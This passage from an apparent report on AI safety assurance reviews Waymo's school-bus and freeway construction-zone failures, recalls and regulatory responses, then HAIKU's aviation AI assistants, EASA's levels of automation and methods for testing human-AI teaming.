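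The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. The bus was on the far side of the road, and the three cars that passed it could have briefly blocked the view. If the agent was looking at a still picture, the picture might have been taken between flashes of the lights. An outdated picture is a less likely explanation, because the bus was showing its signals before the Waymo car sent the question and still had its stop arms out when the car passed.

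Time pressure may have contributed. The preliminary report does not state how long the agent took, how many other questions were waiting or whether Waymo sets a target for response times. A target for speed but not accuracy would encourage quick guesses. Other cars driving past the bus could also have given the impression that its signals were off.

The car moved after a single answer from a remote agent, and the NTSB's account mentions no second check. Waymo told Markey that the software can reject an agent's suggestion. But the software sends a question when its confidence is low, which is when it has the least basis for rejecting the answer. For a school bus, the car could stay stopped until both the agent and the car's cameras indicated that the bus's signals were off.

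A second agent might also help, but agents looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake, so the second should see a later picture or one from a different camera. If each agent wrongly answers "No" for one bus in 200, both would be wrong for one in 40,000 only if their mistakes were independent.

### School-bus violations and the first fix

Most of the known violations came before that morning. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software includes features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts other road users' behaviour. That change made the features dangerous, because a car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

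On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and concluded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar earlier incidents were likely. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo first replied that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. That may explain why the car started to move, but it then drove the whole length of the side with the stop arm.

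Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, Austin's school district, which had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, asked Waymo to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses. It requested a suspension from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall.

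The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to suspend service (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, issued after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Asked for comment, Waymo cited its low rate of injury crashes, which does not address the recurring violation.

Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

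This fault probably does not explain every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May, but the faulty release dates from August. The wrong answer in January involved a different fault, since the car waited for the bus until an agent told it that the signals were off. Fixing the cause that engineers found can therefore leave the hazard in place.

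The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, when the Austin count was 23, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency later added a violation from 25 March.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

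Both statements could be true, and neither settles the question. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, but NHTSA could count incidents for almost a year afterwards. Suppose there were 30 violations in those two months and 40 in the next four. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 15 to 10. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

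The Austin counts suggest that the fix had some effect. The district recorded 19 violations in about the first three months of the school year and four more in the following two months, which included the winter holiday. If violations had continued at one every two weeks of term, there would have been about ten between April and early November 2026, and the chance of none would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Waymo's claim that there were none, if accurate, is good evidence that something had improved by the spring.

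However, violations can occur without being cited. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing. The best place to test the claim is a district with cameras on its buses and many Waymo cars on its roads.

Waymo had also claimed in December 2025 that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, as well as the number they passed. Human drivers often break this law too, and on the street in Austin five other vehicles passed the same bus. But that did not make the Waymo car any less dangerous to the children.

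### Cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

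On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. He wrote on X that he had "felt utterly helpless", in a post quoted in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

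Waymo stopped freeway rides, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and updated all 3,871 vehicles by the end of that month. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down inside them. During the pause, the company used simulation and testing to check how the cars reacted, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, and later in other cities.

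The remedy also made remote agents better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This could help the car get out safely but is unlikely to keep it from entering. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be among the workers before an agent had understood the question. Remote assistance works best when the car can safely stop and wait, which it usually cannot do in a freeway lane.

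### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

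California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban became public on 17 November and has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo replied that the events on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

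The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety here, because a few cars can pass through a construction zone without hitting anyone if the workers happen to be elsewhere. Waymo's general crash record adds little, since its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

The number of cars involved also suggests a hazard particular to fleets. A human driver may correctly read a line of cones that the driver ahead misread, but Waymo's cars share the same software, so a layout that confuses one is likely to confuse those behind it. This apparently happened with seven cars in May and three in November. The shared software also helps Waymo limit the damage, because it can route the rest of the fleet away from that road if it can detect the first incursion within seconds. A safety case for freeway driving should specify how quickly this happens and include evidence from drills.

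### Evidence for accepting a software fix

Waymo's changes failed to prevent similar events on three occasions.

| Change | Similar events afterwards |
|---|---|
| School-bus software, completed on 17 November 2025 | Violations in Austin over the winter and on 25 March 2026 |
| Measures for freeway closures after the Phoenix events of April 2026 | Seven cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
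| Construction-zone software, completed by 29 June 2026 | Three cars drove into a closure near Burlingame on 5 November |

Koopman asks how anyone can be confident that a fix has worked when a company announces one in future. The first step must be to replay the original failures. The old software should fail, which shows that the test reproduces the problem, and the new software should pass. But as with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, success on a known case is weak evidence about new ones. The following evidence would be more convincing.

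| Claim | School buses | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| The fix works in new situations | Tests with buses seen from side streets or partly hidden by traffic | Tests with missing cones, unusual signs and police directing traffic |
| The car stays safe when help is wrong or late | Tests in which the agent wrongly answers "No" | Tests in which no answer arrives |
| Agents answer correctly | Recorded scenes, mixed into ordinary shifts without warning | The same, with answers timed |
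| The hazard is now rare in service | Violations per stopped bus encountered | Incursions per closure encountered |

The last row requires a target and enough encounters to test it. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, a fleet would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for fatal crashes. Waymo could collect many of these encounters with a specialist behind the wheel and count each time the specialist has to intervene. It should set the target beforehand, and someone outside the company should check the count using bus cameras or reports from road crews.

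The DMV's announced conditions specify the situations that Waymo's cars must handle but not an acceptable failure rate. Adding one would make it easier to justify either lifting the ban or keeping it.

A company also needs a rule for what its cars may do while the evidence is incomplete. Suspending service in Austin for more than eight hours each school day would have been costly, but Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from stopped buses. He also argues that states should treat a fleet somewhat like a human driver who collects penalty points, and restrict it after repeated violations. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April 2026 allow California's DMV to impose restrictions limited to particular conditions. The DMV could therefore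 bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue operating on city streets.

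## AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers

Researchers in European aviation are trying to find problems with AI assistants before the assistants enter service, by writing human factors requirements for prototypes. Waymo, by contrast, corrected its software only after its cars had driven past school buses and into construction zones on public roads. Much of the aviation work took place in HAIKU, an EU-funded project that ended in 2025 and studied six AI tools for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Its assistants for pilots and controllers have not entered service, so the evidence comes from simulators, workshops and expert reviews.

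### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how much of the deciding and acting they take over. The table follows the descriptions in Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Takes all decisions |
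| 1B | Supports a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Proposes a solution and carries it out as directed | Accepts the proposal or chooses another solution |
| 2B | Chooses solutions and carries them out | Supervises and can override |
| 3A | Takes all decisions within set conditions | Steps in if the system asks |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Has no role in the operation |

Aviation AI has three levels: assistance (Level 1), human-AI teaming (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025), the largest change for pilots and controllers may come between Levels 2A and 2B. At 2A, the AI follows a fixed division of tasks to help a person reach their own goal. At 2B, the person and the AI share a goal and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes, so each needs to know what the other is currently doing.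 No civil aircraft yet has an AI system that works this way.

### The HAIKU requirements

Kirwan, a human factors specialist at the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, drew up HAIKU's requirements from seven decades of human factors research and from existing guidance, including EASA's. Most are questions, each of which a design team answers with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided" and a justification.

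| Area | Requirements | Example or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users help to identify hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the person reject a task from the AI? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the user ask how uncertain the advice is? |
| Communication | 21 | Does the AI avoid imitating human emotions? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? |
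| Errors and failure management | 13 | Have users seen examples of wrong advice in training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

Kirwan gives a total of 165 requirements, although the counts he lists add up to 167. Sense-making is the largest area because it covers what is happening, why, and why the AI recommends a particular response. Only 51 requirements overlap with EASA's guidance. Many of the others concern matters that a safety regulator might leave to employers, such as staffing levels and whether people will still find their jobs rewarding.

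The HAIKU teams typically spent a full day working through the questions. They could not answer many of the questions about training and organisational readiness because their prototypes were too early in development.

### From a broad requirement to a test

A requirement is useful to a tester only if a system can fail it. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), one of HAIKU's tools, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Under EASA's guidance, an AI system should tolerate its users' errors. Stroeve and colleagues report that for ISA this became a requirement to adjust to a controller's manual input and keep recommending sequences. A tester can check this in a simulator by clearing an aircraft out of the suggested order and seeing whether ISA produces a workable new sequence.

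Under another EASA objective, designers should decide when explanations will be available based on how urgent the situation is. The ISA version specifies "minimum delay" for explanations of sequence changes, which is still too vague because two testers could disagree about whether a four-second delay passes. A stricter version might require an explanation within two seconds for at least 95% of changes. ISA highlights each change for ten seconds, so the controller would usually have at least eight seconds to read the explanation and respond. These limits are hypothetical, but explanations did not always arrive in time in the simulator trials.

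### FOCUS: help for a startled pilot

A sudden event such as a lightning strike can startle a pilot and disrupt their thinking for about 20 seconds. Commercial airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can help the other in an emergency. HAIKU's FOCUS assistant (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations) is for a possible future aircraft with only one pilot.

FOCUS uses sensors to measure the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a machine-learning model checks the data for signs of startle. FOCUS also tracks the pilot's eyes and uses the aircraft's data and the standard emergency procedures to work out which instrument the pilot should be checking. If the pilot is looking elsewhere, FOCUS highlights that instrument, for example the vertical speed display. Once the pilot has looked at it, FOCUS moves on to the next instrument and highlights it only if the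 pilot does not find it unaided. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout and can switch FOCUS off at any time.

A team at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, tested FOCUS in a fixed Airbus A320 simulator with a lightning-strike scenario. The five pilots in the first trial liked the colour-coding but found red too strong, and suggested adding a voice. The team added spoken prompts such as "vertical speed!" and tested its changes with 12 pilots in a second trial. FOCUS also showed its assessment of the situation on a tablet beside the pilot, but the pilots had no time to use it during the emergency, which shows that an explanation can meet a requirement without helping the person it is for.

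The requirements review raised 27 more issues. As a result, the team refined how the display shows whether FOCUS is on and used workload measures. The team also considered whether FOCUS might interfere with other cockpit alerts, and how a pilot following prompts from one instrument to the next can keep an overview of the emergency.

Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly, but he gives no recovery times and describes no comparison with pilots who flew without it. The team was still analysing the second trial. The samples were also small. Even if all 12 pilots in the second trial had recovered without a mistake, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

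A trial built around a lightning strike also cannot measure how often FOCUS would activate when the pilot was not startled. If a pilot were badly startled on one flight in 1,000, and the system wrongly detected startle on one flight in 100, it would produce about ten false activations for every correct one. A pilot who had cancelled many false activations might also cancel a correct one.

It is unclear whether FOCUS can replace a second pilot, who can notice a wrong decision, speak to controllers or take over the aircraft. FOCUS only directs the pilot's attention. As with Uber's move from two test-car operators to one, the safety case would have to cover everything the absent person used to do.

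### COMBI and ISA

COMBI helps a two-pilot crew choose another airport when they can reach neither their destination nor their planned alternative, for example because of a storm. Finding one themselves can take the pilots 12 to 15 minutes, because they have to consider fuel, runway length, weather, ground services and how passengers will complete their journeys. COMBI suggests up to three in less than a minute. The pilots can see which factors it prioritised, change the priorities or ignore the suggestions.

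Twelve pilots tried COMBI in a simulator. Kirwan estimates that COMBI would save a crew at least ten minutes. They would save less time if they checked its suggestions thoroughly, and a fast answer is of little use if it leaves out something important. The developers were still adjusting COMBI to match pilots' expertise and preferences.

ISA is for tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain. It predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, calculates a runway sequence and shows it on the electronic strips that controllers use to keep track of flights. Suppose one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land after that. If the third approaches too fast, ISA moves it ahead of the departure, marks the change in flashing magenta and gives a short reason. Otherwise, the departing aircraft might have to abort its take-off and the arriving one might have to abandon its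 landing, a manoeuvre called a go-around.

A controller who disagrees with the new sequence clicks on the departing flight and clears it by radio, and the click makes ISA update the sequence. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the new sequence stays on the strips. ISA would be classed as 2A under EASA's guidance, meaning that a person validates each proposal, but a distracted controller may let a change through without seeing it.

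### Technology readiness and human readiness

Engineers often describe a product's maturity with NASA's nine technology readiness levels. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has published a matching human readiness scale, which measures how ready a technology is for its intended users in the intended setting.

| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Designers have modelled and tested parts of the users' task |
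| 5 | Components work in relevant conditions | Evaluators have tested prototypes in realistic simulations of part of the task |
| 6 | A prototype works in relevant conditions | The design works for users in a high-fidelity simulator or a real setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational setting | Representative users have tested the design there |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in use | People use it successfully, and the organisation monitors how they and the system perform together |

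The two levels can differ. For example, software might calculate runway sequences reliably in a working tower when controllers have seen only pictures of its screen. Google's eye-screening system had a similar gap when it reached Thai clinics. The society's standard recommends keeping the two levels aligned, because a gap can put the whole programme at risk.

### How the NLR framework assessed ISA

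The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the development of a framework for assessing ten areas, including safety, human factors, security, efficiency and legal liability. Assessors first set criteria, describe the people and technology as one system, and list conditions that could vary, such as wind or a controller's reaction time. They build critical scenarios from these conditions, then rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If they are too uncertain to choose one rating, they record several, and they can gather better evidence before deciding what to do.

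In one of ISA's critical scenarios, an aircraft is about to land and another is waiting to depart. ISA calculates that there is time for the departure to go first and changes the sequence. The controller is watching something near the runway and misses the change. After some confusion, the controller follows the sequence on the screen and clears the departure, but the delay has left too little time, and the arriving aircraft has to go around. An error in ISA's predicted landing time would make this worse. If nobody recognised the situation in time, the aircraft could collide.

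The ISA team used several methods to look for such problems. Focus groups with controllers settled who should do what, and limited ISA to suggesting the next three aircraft. Six people, including three controllers who had tried ISA, then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group asks what would happen if, for example, a step in a task did not occur ("not done") or something else occurred instead ("other than"). For ISA's detection of an aircraft catching up with the one ahead, "not done" meant a missed conflict and "other than" meant a false alarm.

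One expert and a moderator completed a separate safety questionnaire in less than two hours. It showed that the team had not yet analysed how ISA would behave during a hijacking or when an aircraft was short of fuel. Finally, tower controllers used the prototype in eight sessions in a full training simulator. They valued it as an extra safety net and found its explanations clear, but thought it somewhat cautious and sometimes inefficient.

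Stroeve and colleagues assessed ISA in seven of the ten areas. They rated safety, human factors, resilience and accountability between tolerable and acceptable, but found that responsibility and liability might still be unacceptable. Liability is a practical concern for controllers because a court may ask why they followed bad advice without recognising it, or why they ignored good advice. This could put them in the position of the human in Elish's moral crumple zone.

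### Findings that changed the design

The assessment led to specific recommendations, which ISA's designers and managers accepted.

| Finding | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Controllers may not detect a wrong sequence | Show how certain ISA is, and train controllers in when its advice is less reliable |
| The arrival-time model learned from simulator traffic | Develop the model with data from real flights |
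| Explanations sometimes arrive late | Speed up recalculation and give explanations earlier |
| Controllers may rely on ISA too much | Give refresher training and have controllers sometimes work without ISA |
| A controller may be liable after bad advice | Define each party's liability for different types of incident |

Some controllers wanted ISA to adapt to their personal working style, which might make it more efficient. But colleagues would then work with different margins of risk, which could complicate teamwork and training, make ISA less useful as a safety net and increase legal risks.

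The ISA prototype had completed level 5 on both scales, and the simulator trials could have taken it to level 6. Stroeve and colleagues concluded that it had not reached level 6 because the trials had revealed too much that needed improvement. ISA therefore could not move on to testing in a working tower.

### Limits of early testing

Early reviews take much less staff time than simulator studies. The focus groups, questionnaires, task analysis and expert reviews of ISA took about 75 person-days in total, if everyone involved worked full time. The simulator study occupied eight people for 90 days, or up to 720 person-days. Finding a confusing display in a workshop also takes much less work than redesigning it after an airport has trained its controllers.

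A team can answer yes to a checklist question on thin evidence. One question in the HAIKU checklist is whether people can detect the AI's errors and intervene. The answer was yes for all three assistants because users had noticed mistakes in the simulations, but users can report only the mistakes they notice. Stroeve and colleagues later listed controllers' ability to detect wrong sequences as uncertain and recommended planting errors in future simulations. When the AI Clinician researchers planted errors, doctors did not stop all of them.

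Planting errors in ISA's sequences would give better, but not conclusive, evidence of whether controllers catch them. Showing with 95% confidence that controllers miss fewer than 1 in 100 wrong sequences would take about 300 planted errors without a miss. That is almost 40 in each of eight sessions, and controllers who met so many errors would soon stop trusting ISA and check everything. In a real tower, errors would probably be rare and controllers less watchful.

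Short trials also reveal little about complacency. The HAIKU participants did not overtrust the assistants, but they knew they were testing prototypes. Drivers in the automated-car study were using their phones within a week. Kirwan suggests simulations lasting months, which would be expensive but much better suited to studying complacency.

Evidence on the methods themselves is also limited. The design teams found the HAIKU review useful and it led to changes, but nobody has shown that it finds more hazards than other methods or leads to safer operations. Kirwan wrote the requirements, worked on HAIKU and co-wrote the assessment of ISA, so an independent team should repeat the exercise. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate their framework on a system at such an early stage. The framework also excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in use.

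### EASA's proposed rules

The EU's AI Act treats aircraft and air traffic systems differently from other high-risk products. It amended aviation law so that future aviation rules must take its high-risk requirements into account. EASA responded by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The public had three months to comment.

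Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. FOCUS, COMBI and ISA would all fall within those levels. The human factors content probably builds on EASA's earlier concept paper, which EASA planned to turn into rules and accepted ways of complying with them. In that paper, EASA calls for AI that tolerates user errors and gives clear, unambiguous and well-timed explanations. In complex situations, the AI should also recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one. EASA has since drafted a third issue of the paper that extends the guidance to Level 3.

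These objectives set out what developers should consider, but for many of them developers choose the pass mark themselves, as in the ISA example. A regulator would need to check both the pass mark and the evidence from users.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was an April update to aerodrome rules. In July, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that the regulations on AI approval still needed to be formalised. The specifications were therefore probably still proposals in late 2026, although developers can already use the guidance.

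The first approvals may go to simpler tools than HAIKU's. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, an undated Aviation Week article, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. As of July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues knew of no AI-based system in operational use in cockpits or air traffic control rooms, except for less critical purposes such as weather prediction. ISA had not gone into operation at Alicante.
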